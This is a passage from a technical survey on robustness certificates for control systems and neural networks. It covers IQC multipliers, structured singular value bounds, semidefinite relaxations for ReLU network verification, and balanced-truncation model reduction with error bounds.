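An example from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA shows how much longer a larger program takes on a realistic model. The system, a transport aircraft's flight control loop, has 15 states, a rate limiter and four uncertain parameters: centre of gravity, mass, Mach number and airspeed. The bound is on the tracking error, scaled to equal 1 without uncertainty. If Mach number and airspeed may vary arbitrarily fast, the program has 39 states and proves a bound of 4.976 in 17 seconds. If they are constant,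 it has 63 states and proves a bound of 1.304 in 120 seconds. If their rate of change is limited, it proves a bound of 1.571 in 124 seconds.

The drop from 4.976 to 1.304 shows how much the bound depends on knowing that a parameter is constant, which the program can exploit only with dynamic multipliers. It does not measure the conservatism of static multipliers, because the two bounds cover different sets of flights. The state counts are consistent with first-order filters on both sides of every copy of a constant parameter. Centre of gravity and mass together appear 12 times in the model, so treating them as constant adds 24 states to the original 15. Mach number and airspeed appear another 12 times, which brings the total to 63. The n⁶ rule predicts an 18-fold increase in time per step from 39 to 63 states, while the total time rose sevenfold.

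### Coupling neurons that share an activation function

A multiplier can also become richer without any filters. The diagonal multiplier, with one weight per neuron, ignores the fact that all the neurons apply the same function. Suppose that w₁ = f(v₁) and w₂ = f(v₂), and that f has slopes between 0 and 1. Then

(w₁ − w₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂)) ≥ 0.

This is the incremental quadratic constraint, applied to two neurons at the same moment instead of one neuron at two inputs. The full family replaces the diagonal matrix of weights with a matrix Q whose off-diagonal entries are at most zero and whose rows and columns have nonnegative sums, provided that f(0) = 0. Q need not be symmetric, so m neurons bring m² unknowns. (The constraint does not carry over to changes between two inputs of a whole network, which is why the coupled multiplier in the original LipSDP is invalid.)

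The ReLU allows stronger constraints. Its output w is never negative, w − v is never negative, and at least one of the two is always zero. Multiplying such quantities for neurons i and j gives three kinds of inequality:

wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0,  (wᵢ − vᵢ)(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0,  wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0.

Each product can have its own nonnegative weight. When i = j, the third product is zero, so its weight may have either sign. Tanh violates the first inequality whenever two neurons have inputs of opposite sign, so a certificate that uses these constraints no longer has to cover tanh.

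There are about 2m² ReLU weights, where m is the number of neurons. In a recurrent network with 1,000 states and 1,000 neurons, P has 500,500 unknowns and a diagonal multiplier adds 1,000. Using the matrix Q instead of the diagonal multiplier adds a million, which roughly triples the number of unknowns and multiplies the time to factorise the Newton matrix by 27. Using the ReLU weights instead adds two million, and factorisation takes about 124 times as long as with the diagonal multiplier.

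### Repeated ReLU over time

The 2026 IQCs of Vahedi Noori and colleagues extend the ReLU products across time steps. A ReLU output is never negative, so the product of one neuron's current output and another's output from three steps ago is also nonnegative. The filter stores the last N inputs and outputs of each of the m neurons, which adds 2mN states, and the multiplier assigns weights to products of current and stored values.

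Vahedi Noori and colleagues test the method on a recurrent network with two neurons and four plant states. The table gives their bounds on the gain from disturbance to output and the solution times in seconds. The results in the "slope" columns use only the fact that both neurons share a function with slopes between 0 and 1.

| N | States | Bound, slope | Time, slope | Bound, ReLU | Time, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
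| 0 | 4 | 14.22 | 0.39 | 4.017 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.787 | 0.40 | 1.554 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.698 | 0.57 | 1.300 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 16 | 1.698 | 0.76 | 1.136 | 1.34 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first stored step. It brings the slope bound to 1.787, well below the 4.017 that the ReLU constraints give without memory.

The slope bound then stops at 1.698 because that is the worst-case gain over all functions that satisfy the slope condition. The function w = v has slope 1, so it satisfies the condition, and it makes the network a linear system. Direct calculation shows that this system's gain peaks at about 1.698, near a frequency of 0.37 radians per step. No valid method, whatever its order, can prove a smaller bound from the slope condition.

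The ReLU bound is still falling at N = 3, but it cannot fall much further. A single unit pulse into the first neuron produces a single unit pulse at the output, because both neurons receive negative inputs afterwards and stay at zero. The true gain is therefore at least 1, so the bound of 1.136 exceeds it by at most 14 per cent.

The solution times in this example are a poor guide to those for larger networks. Under n⁶ growth, going from 4 to 16 states would multiply the time by 4,096, but the ReLU time less than tripled, presumably because fixed overheads dominate in such small programs. Times also varied between two runs of the same program at N = 0, which took 0.46 and 0.41 seconds.

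Another way to use several time steps is to rewrite the plant so that each new step covers N + 1 old ones, then apply a static multiplier. In the same example, this gives a ReLU bound of 2.357 at N = 3, in 0.79 seconds. The dynamic multiplier does better at N = 1, with a bound of 1.554 in 0.62 seconds.

### Leaving quadratic inequalities behind

Some of the looseness comes from the inequalities being quadratic. The graph of tanh follows the line w = v near zero and then flattens, so any sector that contains all of it leaves a wide gap. Junnarkar, Seiler and Arcak (2026), in *Polynomial Constraints for Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, use polynomials of higher degree instead. One of their constraints for tanh is

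(v − w³ − w)(w³/6 + w − v) ≥ 0,

which confines the graph to the narrow region between two cubic curves. It holds only for moderate v, so it supports a certificate only for motions that stay in that range.

Using such a constraint requires proving that one polynomial is nonnegative wherever others are. Sum-of-squares programming does this by writing polynomials as sums of squares, which it finds by solving a semidefinite program. The certificate is still semidefinite, but V may now be a polynomial of degree higher than two.

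Junnarkar and colleagues estimate regions of attraction, the sets of starting states from which a system returns to rest. For a chain of three integrators whose control signal saturates like tanh, the sector constraint certifies a volume of 154 in 265 seconds, and the polynomial constraints certify 520 in 309 seconds. For a two-state system with an exponential term, the sector constraint certifies an area of 1.16 in 67 seconds, and further iterations do not improve this result. A polynomial constraint certifies 5.99 in 190 seconds and 25.6 in 1,593 seconds. They describe the last result as 16 times larger than the sector result, although the areas they list give a factor of 22.

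The optimisation that constructs the constraints enforces them only at a finite list of points, so they need to be checked between those points as well. Junnarkar and colleagues use root-finding to look for violations there, and the certificate may be invalid if this search misses one.

Polynomial constraints can avoid the states that dynamic filters would add, and if the total degree of the program stays fixed, its size hardly changes. But sum-of-squares programs grow combinatorially with the number of states, as Junnarkar and colleagues acknowledge. A certificate of degree 6 in four variables, as for the three integrators, can involve a matrix with 35 rows, one for each product of at most three variables. For the plant with 50 states and 10 uncertain channels, the matrix would have 39,711 rows and almost 800 million unknowns. Even with the fourth-order filters, P has only 8,515 unknowns.

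### Choosing the order and the poles

The examples suggest starting with a static multiplier, moving to order 1, and raising the order further only while the bound improves. If a known member of the uncertainty class already attains the bound, as w = v does for the slope condition above, a higher order cannot improve it.

The order can differ between channels. *Conducting IQC analysis*, the manual for the open-source MATLAB package iqcToolbox, explains how to set the basis length separately for each multiplier. In the 50-state example, second-order filters on two channels and static multipliers on the other eight give 58 states and a 2.4-fold increase in time, compared with a 34-fold increase for second-order filters on all ten channels. Inequalities that describe the same block should share one set of filters because, as Holicki and Scherer point out, using different filters for each inequality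 makes P much larger.

The pole p has to be chosen by trial and error, because the multiplier does not depend linearly on p and the program cannot optimise it. The filter 1/(s + p) changes most around the frequency p, so a sensible first guess is a value in the frequency range where the loop is closest to instability. Sometimes the choice hardly matters. In the crosswise loop with two blocks, for example, only the ratio h₂/h₁ affects the result, and at order 1 the pole cancels from this ratio if both weights use the same filters.

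If the critical frequency is unknown, several different poles can replace powers of a single one. For a multiplier that describes disturbances with a flat spectrum, iqcToolbox uses one pole by default, and in the manual's example this gives no better bound than leaving the multiplier out. Eight discrete-time poles spaced evenly between −0.9 and 0.9 improve the bound. The manual warns that a basis of 100 poles would slow the solver considerably and might even give a worse result. In exact arithmetic, enlarging a basis cannot weaken the bound, but solvers tend to lose accuracy on programs near the limit of what they can handle. If the bound rises as the basis grows, that is a sign of numerical error, and the engineer should return to the smaller basis.

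## How much conservatism remains with unlimited computing power?

With unlimited computing power, an engineer could raise the multiplier order until the bound stopped improving. Any remaining conservatism comes from the class of multipliers itself. Control engineers have studied this conservatism mainly through the structured singular value.

### The structured singular value

At a single frequency, the plant is a complex matrix M and the uncertain blocks form a block-diagonal matrix Δ. The structured singular value μ(M) is 1 divided by the size of the smallest Δ with this block pattern that makes I − MΔ singular, where size means the largest singular value. With such a Δ, the loop can oscillate without any disturbance. The loop is stable for all blocks that are linear, time-invariant and have gain at most 1 exactly when μ stays below 1 at every frequency.

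The standard upper bound on μ(M) comes from rescaling. Let D be the diagonal matrix that multiplies each block's signals by a single positive weight. Since DΔ = ΔD, the rescaling leaves the loop unchanged, so μ(M) is at most the largest singular value of DMD⁻¹. The scaling bound is the smallest such value over all D. It is also the best bound provable with the frequency-dependent gain multipliers of the previous section, where h₁ and h₂ correspond to the squares of the weights in D.

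In the crosswise loop with two blocks, M has only two nonzero entries, k/(1 + jω) and jωk/(1 + jω). The best weights make these entries equal in size, which makes the bound equal to μ, at k√(ω/(1 + ω²)). This is largest at ω = 1, where it equals k/√2, so the bound again gives the exact limit, k = √2.

### Which block structures leave no gap

That loop is one of the few cases with a guarantee. A full block can be any complex matrix of its size, while a repeated scalar is a single number in several places. Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst (2014) report in *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* that, with s repeated complex scalars and f full blocks, the scaling bound equals μ for every M if and only if 2s + f ≤ 3. Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu (1997) proved the corresponding rule in *A Dual Formulation of Mixed and on the Losslessness of Scaling* for cases where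 some of the scalars are real and the bound uses a second set of scalings for them. Each real scalar also adds 2 to the sum, so the aircraft model with four constant parameters has a sum of at least 8, far above the limit. For such mixed problems, Fu and Barabanov (1997) found other multipliers in *Improved Upper Bounds for the Mixed Structured Singular Value* whose bounds are never looser than the usual ones.

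For some special matrices, the bound is exact with more blocks. Troeng (2020) proved in *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* that it is exact for up to five full blocks if M is real, and gave a counterexample for six. If all entries of M are also nonnegative, the bound is exact for any number of blocks. According to *Stability and performance analysis of linear positive systems with delays* (2017), constant scalings similarly give exact stability conditions for positive systems, whose states never become negative.

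Troeng's proof shows where the limits of three and five blocks come from. Suppose the scaling bound is 1 and no rescaling improves it. The directions in which M has gain 1 correspond to vectors η. To keep an oscillation going, each block must return as much energy as it receives, which gives one quadratic equation in η per block. One equation is redundant because the total energies agree, so F blocks leave F − 1 equations. μ equals 1 only if a single vector η solves all of them, whereas the scaling bound equals 1 if they hold for a sum over several vectors, that is, for a positive semidefinite matrix X that need not have rank one. With at most two equations, and so at most three blocks, a single complex vector always suffices. When M is real, two real vectors can serve as the real and imaginary parts of one complex vector, which raises the limit to four equations, or five blocks.

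Blaise Morton and John Doyle's classic counterexample has four scalar blocks and therefore three equations. The table uses Troeng's version and lists, for two vectors η₁ and η₂, the energy each block receives and the energy it would have to return.

| Block | Receives, η₁ | Must return, η₁ | Receives, η₂ | Must return, η₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
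| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

With η₁ alone, block 4 would have to return twice the energy it receives, and with η₂ alone, block 1 would have to return energy without receiving any. No combination of the two vectors solves all three equations either. But if we add the energies for η₁ and η₂, every block returns as much energy as it receives, so the scaling bound is 1. Direct calculation gives μ ≈ 0.90, so the blocks could be 11 per cent larger than the bound allows before any of them could destabilise the loop.

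### How large the gap can become

Sergei Treil's *The gap between complex structured singular value µ and its upper bound is infinite* shows that the ratio of the upper bound to μ can exceed any given number as the number of blocks grows. Megretski's *On the gap between structured singular values and their upper bounds* (1993) shows that the worst-case ratio grows at most linearly with the number of blocks. For the diagonal uncertainty that Treil studied, the ratio is therefore bounded when the number of blocks is fixed, although Ball and colleagues write that the gap is unbounded even then.

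In practice, an engineer can measure the gap by searching for a small Δ that destabilises the loop, since any such Δ gives a lower bound on μ. Young and Doyle developed a power algorithm for this search that runs in polynomial time and, in their words, "usually gives good answers". ONERA reports that this algorithm and a separate method for purely real problems give very accurate results in very little computing time. Seiler, Packard and Balas (2010), in *A Gain-Based Lower Bound Algorithm for Real and Mixed µ Problems*, also found good lower bounds on problems of small to moderate size.

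Control engineers generally report that the upper and lower bounds are close, so Treil's matrices do not seem typical of their problems. But those problems usually have fewer than 100 uncertain parameters. A network with thousands of neurons has far more blocks, so good results on aircraft models are weak evidence that the bounds would also be close for the network.

### When the blocks may vary with time

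The table above also shows what kind of system would attain the scaling bound. Suppose the plant multiplies its input by M at every time step, and the signals follow η₁ at odd steps and η₂ at even steps. Block 1 receives 1/4 at each odd step and returns it at the next step, and block 4 covers its shortfall at odd steps with the surplus from even steps. Blocks with memory that change their behaviour from step to step can do this, unlike a fixed number δ. If such blocks are possible, the loop oscillates at the bound.

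Ball and colleagues prove that if the entries of Δ may be arbitrary linear operators on signals instead of numbers, the structured singular value of the enlarged problem equals the scaling bound for every M. They trace the idea to work in the 1990s by Alexandre Megretski and Treil, by Jeff Shamma, and by Fernando Paganini. Shamma showed that constant scalings give the exact condition for blocks that may vary arbitrarily fast. Kameshwar Poolla and Ashok Tikku showed that frequency-dependent scalings are exact for blocks that vary arbitrarily slowly.

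The crosswise loop, which constant weights certify only for k < 1, illustrates the difference. If k is slightly above 1, one time-varying block can turn a slow signal into a fast one, which the plant passes on with a gain close to k, and the other block can turn it back into a slow one. The signal then grows by a factor of nearly k² each time around the loop. The limit k = 1 is therefore exact for such time-varying blocks, and using frequency-dependent weights to raise it to √2 would certify unstable loops.

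The scaling bound is therefore conservative only if the real blocks are more restricted than the multiplier assumes. Van Scoy and Lessard (2019), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints*, prove a similar result for discrete-time signals. When the best convergence rate that the LMI can prove is exactly 1, they construct a trajectory that satisfies every IQC and does not decay. The construction needs a technical condition that is NP-hard to check in general. When the condition holds, no proof based on the same IQCs can do better, so a stronger certificate requires another inequality that the real block satisfies.

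### What the hardness results imply

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in the class NP quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible. Richard Braatz, Peter Young, Doyle and Manfred Morari proved in 1994 that computing μ is NP-hard when some of the uncertain parameters are real. Onur Toker and Hitay Özbay extended the result to purely complex blocks. Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman showed in 2018 that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, even for a two-layer ReLU network.

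It follows that, unless P = NP, every bound that a computer can always calculate in polynomial time is inexact for some systems. The theorems do not establish how many such systems there are or how large the error is. The exact answer is still within reach of unlimited computing power, since a computer could split the set of uncertainties into ever smaller pieces and bound each piece separately. The gap described above comes from restricting the search to a particular class of multipliers, and searching outside that class can close it.

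Instances of the same size can also differ greatly in difficulty. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tried to compute the robust error of handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, using an exact solver. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some perturbation of at most a given size. For a network trained to be easy to verify, the solver finished within its limit of an hour per problem and gave an exact robust error of 14.45 per cent. For a network of the same shape trained on adversarial examples, it often ran out of time and could only place the robust error between 16.25 and 34.37 per cent.

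### The barrier for one neuron at a time

Many fast verifiers replace each ReLU with linear inequalities. If the input y of a neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of z = ReLU(y) is the triangle

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

Bound propagation methods such as CROWN use this triangle or a looser relaxation. Salman and colleagues proved that no method in this family, including those that work with the dual problem, can give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the exact triangle for every neuron.

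A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the loss. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The largest possible value of z₁ + z₂ is 2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons have input 1 and output 1. But their inputs can range from −2 to 2, so the triangles allow each output to be as large as 1.5 there, and the linear program gives a bound of 3.

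To find out how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the optimal linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, using more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives some of their robust-error results for the networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Training | Largest perturbation | Attack | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Optimal triangle bound | Faster bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
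| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Against the faster bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the first two networks, solving the linear programs to optimality lowers the bound by about ten percentage points, but the bound remains far above even the exact solver's upper limit. Salman and colleagues also bounded the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, using ten images per data set. For digit classifiers that were not trained to be verifiable, an attack found perturbations 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified value. Part of that gap may arise because the attack does not necessarily find the smallest perturbation. For networks trained against the bound, little conservatism remains.

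The barrier applies to relaxations that describe a neuron only through y. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes this barrier by using all of the neuron's inputs, while still treating one neuron at a time. In the example, x₁ ≤ 1 implies z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these inequalities gives the exact bound of 2. On benchmark networks, a fast propagation method based on such inequalities outperformed the best possible method subject to the barrier.

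### Why a semidefinite program can pass the barrier

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the ReLU by z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0. Its program treats every product of two variables as a separate unknown and requires the matrix of these products to be positive semidefinite. An exact description would also require the matrix to have rank one. Dropping this condition makes the problem convex and creates the gap, as with the matrix X in Troeng's proof.

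In the example with two neurons, let Y₁ and Y₂ be the unknowns that stand for the squares of the two inputs. The program implies zᵢ ≤ (yᵢ + √Yᵢ)/2 for each neuron. Because both neurons read the same x₁ and x₂, it also implies Y₁ + Y₂ ≤ 4, and so √Y₁ + √Y₂ ≤ 2√2. With y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2, this gives

z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

This is better than 3 because Y₁ and Y₂ cannot both be at their maximum, a link that the two triangles miss.

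The SDP is not always tighter than the triangle relaxation, and Salman and colleagues mention layers with a single neuron as an exception. For a neuron whose input lies between −1 and 3, the triangle relaxation limits the output to 0.75 when the input is 0, while the SDP allows 0.87. A program can include both kinds of constraint.

### One hidden layer and several

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) works out when the SDP is exact for a modified attack problem, in which the attacker wants the smallest change to an input x̂ that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a target ẑ. For a single neuron with ẑ = 1 and x̂ = −1, the SDP is exact if ρ is below 1/2 or at least 1. At ρ = 0.8, the input has to rise to 0.2, a change of 1.2, but the SDP gives a lower bound of only about 1.04.

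For a whole hidden layer, Zhang proves that the SDP is exact if either ρ is small enough compared with the smallest entry of the target and the starting point is not too far away, or ρ is so large that no change is needed. The ordinary attack problem, in which any misclassification counts, corresponds to letting ρ go to infinity while the target also moves away. The SDP is often loose for that problem, even with one layer.

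A second layer usually destroys exactness. ReLU(ReLU(x)) is the same function as ReLU(x), yet its SDP can give a weaker bound. The first ReLU's output then has to satisfy a nonconvex constraint bounded by a hyperbola, instead of the ball in the one-layer program. Zhang tested this on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, with 1,000 instances of the modified problem. The SDP solution was numerically rank one in 100 per cent of instances with one layer and 0 per cent with two or more. A solution that fails this test shows that the bound is not exact, but not how far off it is.

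*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) gives conditions under which a relaxation in the sum-of-squares hierarchy is exact. The hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly large SDPs whose bounds converge to the exact answer. Earlier results covered a single neuron, an ellipsoidal input set, and neurons that share no inputs. The new theorem covers layers in which each neuron of undecided sign shares inputs with at most one other, under further conditions on how the pair shares them. It does not apply to an ordinary dense layer, where every neuron shares inputs with every other. The hierarchy still converges for such layers, but at order 2 a network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons already requires a matrix with 485,605 rows.

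### Requiring every entry to be nonnegative

A less computationally demanding method can recover part of what the rank condition would have enforced. Each neuron can be written as two nonnegative numbers, λ⁺ = z and λ⁻ = z − y, with λ⁺λ⁻ = 0. A positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, each with its own λ⁺ and λ⁻. The SDP requires only that the products λ⁺λ⁻ sum to zero across these terms, so a product of 1 in one term can cancel a product of −1 in another, even though neither term describes a real ReLU. If every entry of every term is nonnegative, the products cannot cancel, so each must be zero.

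*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022), by Robin Brown and colleagues, proves that this requirement makes the relaxation exact. The exact program is convex but NP-hard to solve. The doubly non-negative relaxation keeps only the tractable conditions, that the matrix is positive semidefinite and all its entries are nonnegative. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) uses the same property of the ReLU to tighten bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant near a given input, and adds a test that can confirm that a bound is exact.

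Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, tested the doubly non-negative relaxation on networks with random weights and two inputs restricted to a small square. On 100 networks with one hidden layer of 10 neurons, their method matched the exact answer in 95 per cent of cases. They then varied the width of the hidden layer and, separately, the number of four-neuron hidden layers, testing 100 networks per configuration. The ordinary SDP's bounds became looser as the networks grew, but the doubly non-negative relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances.

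Most of the misses came from the solver, which writes the matrix as the product of a thin matrix and its transpose. This saves memory, but the solver can stop at a local optimum, as it did in up to 16 per cent of cases, depending on the configuration. A local optimum may overstate the safety margin, so the solver's result needs a separate proof that it is the global optimum. Zhang and colleagues found a way to search for this proof, but it requires solving an SDP as large as the original.

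A standard interior-point solver avoids local optima but runs out of memory even on small networks. It failed on a test network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. It is an open question whether the relaxation stays nearly exact for larger, trained networks.

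## Can a large plant be reduced before it is analysed?

Since the time per solver step grows roughly as n⁶, the most direct way to save time is to reduce n. Many large plants behave almost like small ones. For example, a model of a flexible aircraft can have hundreds of states, most of which hardly affect the signals that pass between the plant and the uncertain block. Balanced truncation, the standard reduction method for linear plants, replaces such a model with a smaller one and bounds the difference. A certificate for the original plant has to account for that difference.

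### Balanced truncation

The method ranks states by two energies, which it computes from matrices called Gramians. They solve the Lyapunov equations

AY + YAᵀ + BBᵀ = 0 and AᵀX + XA + CᵀC = 0.

The least input energy that drives the plant from rest to a state x is xᵀY⁻¹x, where Y is the controllability Gramian. If the plant starts at x and receives no input, its output has energy xᵀXx, where X is the observability Gramian. A state that is hard to reach may still have a large effect on the output, so the choice of which states to delete must use both Gramians. Balancing changes the coordinates so that both Gramians equal the same diagonal matrix. Its diagonal entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ, the Hankel singular values, are the square roots of the eigenvalues of YX. The engineer keeps the first r coordinates and deletes the rows and columns of A, B and C that correspond to the rest.

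*On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations* (2020) credits Pernebo and Silverman with the proof that the reduced plant is stable, and Enns with the error bound. If Gᵣ is the frequency response of the reduced plant, then at every frequency

‖G(jω) − Gᵣ(jω)‖ ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ).

For example, the plant with

A = [−1, −1; −1, −1.8], B = [1; 0.6], C = [1, 0.6]

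is already balanced, and both Gramians are diagonal with entries 0.5 and 0.1. Deleting the second state leaves x' = −x + w with v = x, and the bound on the error is 0.2. At ω = 0 the original plant has gain 1.2 and the reduced one has gain 1, so the bound is exact here.

### Adding the error as an uncertain block

When the plant's input is multiplied by k > 0 and a block with gain at most 1 is connected, the reduced plant gives the one-state loop from the beginning, which the gain multiplier certifies for k < 1. But the block w = v destabilises the original plant once 1.2k reaches 1, at k ≈ 0.83. At k = 0.9, the solver returns a correct certificate for the reduced loop, while the original loop can be unstable. A certificate for the reduced model proves nothing about the original without a bound on the reduction error.

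The remedy is to write G = Gᵣ + E and treat E as a second uncertain block. The plant in the analysis is then Gᵣ, with

v = Gᵣw + z, z = E(w),

and the only fact the analysis uses about E is that its gain is at most ε, twice the sum of the discarded values. With a weight h on this fact, the frequency condition requires

|v|² − |w|² + h(ε²|w|² − |z|²)

to be negative. If g is the peak gain of Gᵣ, the weight h = 1 + g/ε achieves this whenever g + ε < 1. In the example g = k and ε = 0.2k, so the certificate covers every k below 1/1.2, which is the exact limit for the original plant. In most plants E and Gᵣ peak at different frequencies, and g + ε then overstates the true peak gain.

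### From 1,000 states to 20

Suppose a plant has 1,000 states and its last 980 Hankel singular values sum to 0.01. Reducing it to 20 states gives an error gain of at most 0.02. With n⁶ growth, the analysis then takes about 16 billion (50⁶) times fewer operations, and the Newton matrix shrinks from 2 terabytes to about 0.35 megabytes. The reduction itself takes on the order of n³ operations.

The price is a smaller margin. The table shows the largest gain of the original uncertain block that the certificate can tolerate.

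| Peak gain of the reduced plant | Tolerated gain, error ignored | Tolerated gain, error included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

For a block whose gain may be as large as 1, the error leaves no margin when the reduced plant's peak gain reaches 0.98. The original loop may still be stable, and the engineer can keep more states in the reduced plant and try again.

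It also helps to compute the peak gain of E rather than rely on the bound, which can be far too large. In a recurrent network of 1,000 neurons, x' = −x + Ww with v = x and weight matrix W, the Hankel singular values are half the singular values of W. If 980 singular values of W are distinct but close to 0.001, the bound on the error is about 0.98, while the true error gain is about 0.001. The Hamiltonian eigenvalue test described earlier can establish the smaller figure in time that grows as n³.

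The network can shrink only if W is close to a low-rank matrix. Reduction keeps every neuron and its multiplier weight, so with 20 states the program still has about 1,200 unknowns, down from 501,500.

### Plants that are hard to reduce

Light damping produces large Hankel singular values. The oscillator 0.02s/(s² + 0.01s + 1), whose resonance fell between the grid points in the earlier example, has two singular values, both equal to 1, and halving its damping doubles them. A reduced model with r states has an error of at least σᵣ₊₁, the (r+1)th largest singular value. A structure with 200 well-separated resonances of similar height has about 400 singular values of similar size, so an accurate model of it needs about 400 states, whatever the reduction method.

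An unstable plant has no Gramians of this kind, because the energies are infinite. If a controller stabilises it, the engineer can reduce the plant and controller together. The engineer can also write G as a ratio of two stable systems, its coprime factors, and reduce those. For instance, 1/(s − 1) is 1/(s + 1) divided by (s − 1)/(s + 1). For port-Hamiltonian systems, which are models built from stored and dissipated energy, *Error bounds for port-Hamiltonian model and controller reduction based on system balancing* (2020) bounds the error in the factors by twice the sum of σᵢ/√(1 + σᵢ²) over the discarded values. This bound does not apply to G itself, so the uncertain block must describe errors in both factors.

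The reduction error a loop can tolerate depends on frequency. With Gᵣ = 0.9/(s + 1) and a block of gain at most 1, the loop tolerates an error of almost 0.1 at ω = 0 but about 0.91 at ω = 10. Frequency-weighted reduction therefore prioritises accuracy where the margin is small, and a filter in the multiplier can describe an error that varies with frequency. A certificate also needs an error bound at frequencies outside the range that the reduction prioritises. *Balanced Truncation of Linear Time-Invariant Systems over Finite-frequency Ranges* (2016) gives a bound for all frequencies that adds two terms to the usual sum, one for the full model and one for the reduced model.

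The reduction also becomes difficult when the plant is very large. With 100,000 states, which is common in models of fluid flow, a single Gramian takes 80 gigabytes to store. According to *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024), the traditional algorithm cannot be applied at this size, so researchers have developed approximate versions. But *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation* (2024) points out that the classical bound assumes exact Gramians and does not directly apply to a model built from approximate ones.

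One possible repair comes from *Model Reduction of LFT Systems*, by Wang, Doyle and colleagues. Their proof of the bound requires the Lyapunov expressions only to be at most zero, rather than exactly zero. An approximate Gramian therefore still gives a valid bound, as long as one verifies that it satisfies these inequalities.

### Reducing the uncertainty as well

The examples so far reduce only the known plant, not the uncertain block. A model can also be large because the same uncertain parameter appears many times, as in ONERA's aircraft model.

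Wang and colleagues treat the parameters the same way as the frequency variable. Each parameter gets its own block in the Gramians, and truncating that block reduces the number of times the parameter appears. The error is at most twice the sum of the discarded values over all blocks. *Model reduction of multidimensional and uncertain systems* (Beck, Doyle and Glover, 1996) is the journal version of the method.

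Lyapunov equations rarely have solutions with this block structure, so the method solves a pair of LMIs instead. These LMIs are as large as the full model, and they have a solution only if a single matrix proves that the uncertain system is stable for all allowed parameters. An engineer who only needs to prove stability therefore has the proof before reducing the model. The method is more useful when many later calculations, such as controller designs, will use the smaller model. Li's *Coprime Factor Model Reduction for Continuous-time Uncertain Systems* extends the approach to systems that are unstable for some parameter values, again using LMIs.

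### Aircraft and a chain of masses

Aircraft engineers achieve large reductions. One team cut a model of the flexible aircraft FLEXOP from 680 states to 19. If computation grows as n⁶, that would reduce the computation for an analysis by a factor of about 2 billion. *Modal matching for LPV model reduction* reports a reduction from 148 states to 15 for an experimental aircraft built to study flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration of the wings.

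The matrices of such models change with flight conditions. Balanced reduction then requires solving a large set of LMIs, which involves heavy computation and numerical problems, so the flutter study reduces the model at individual conditions and aligns the results. It checks accuracy with the ν-gap, a measure of how differently two linear plants behave in feedback. The check supports using the small model for design, but it compares the models only at fixed conditions and does not bound the error while the conditions change. A certificate for the reduced 15-state model would need such a bound to cover the original 148-state model.

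Köhler, Scholz and Zeilinger (2025), in *Robust reduced-order model predictive control using peak-to-peak analysis of filtered signals*, reduce a chain of 50 masses joined by springs and dampers from 100 states to 8. The controller computes a force on the last mass that should bring the first mass to a position limit without crossing it. The full chain crosses the limit when the controller uses the reduced model alone, but stays within it when the controller also includes a bound on the reduction error.

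Enforcing a position limit requires an error bound at every instant, which the energy gain of E does not provide. Köhler and colleagues obtain such a bound from an SDP that includes the full plant and a 9-state filter. Solving the SDP for ten values of a decay rate took 206 seconds, and each plan then took about 0.7 seconds to compute. The filter suppresses slow signals, which the reduced model already reproduces well. With the filter, the error bound is about four orders of magnitude smaller than the bounds from two earlier methods, which both exceed the allowed range of positions. The example has no disturbances, and the method assumes a linear plant that is stable and known exactly.

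Error bounds computed one step at a time can grow quickly. In *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026), each new error bound is ρ times the previous one plus a local error, and ρ may exceed 1. At ρ = 1.1, the initial error's contribution to the bound grows about 117-fold over 50 steps.

### Learned state-space models

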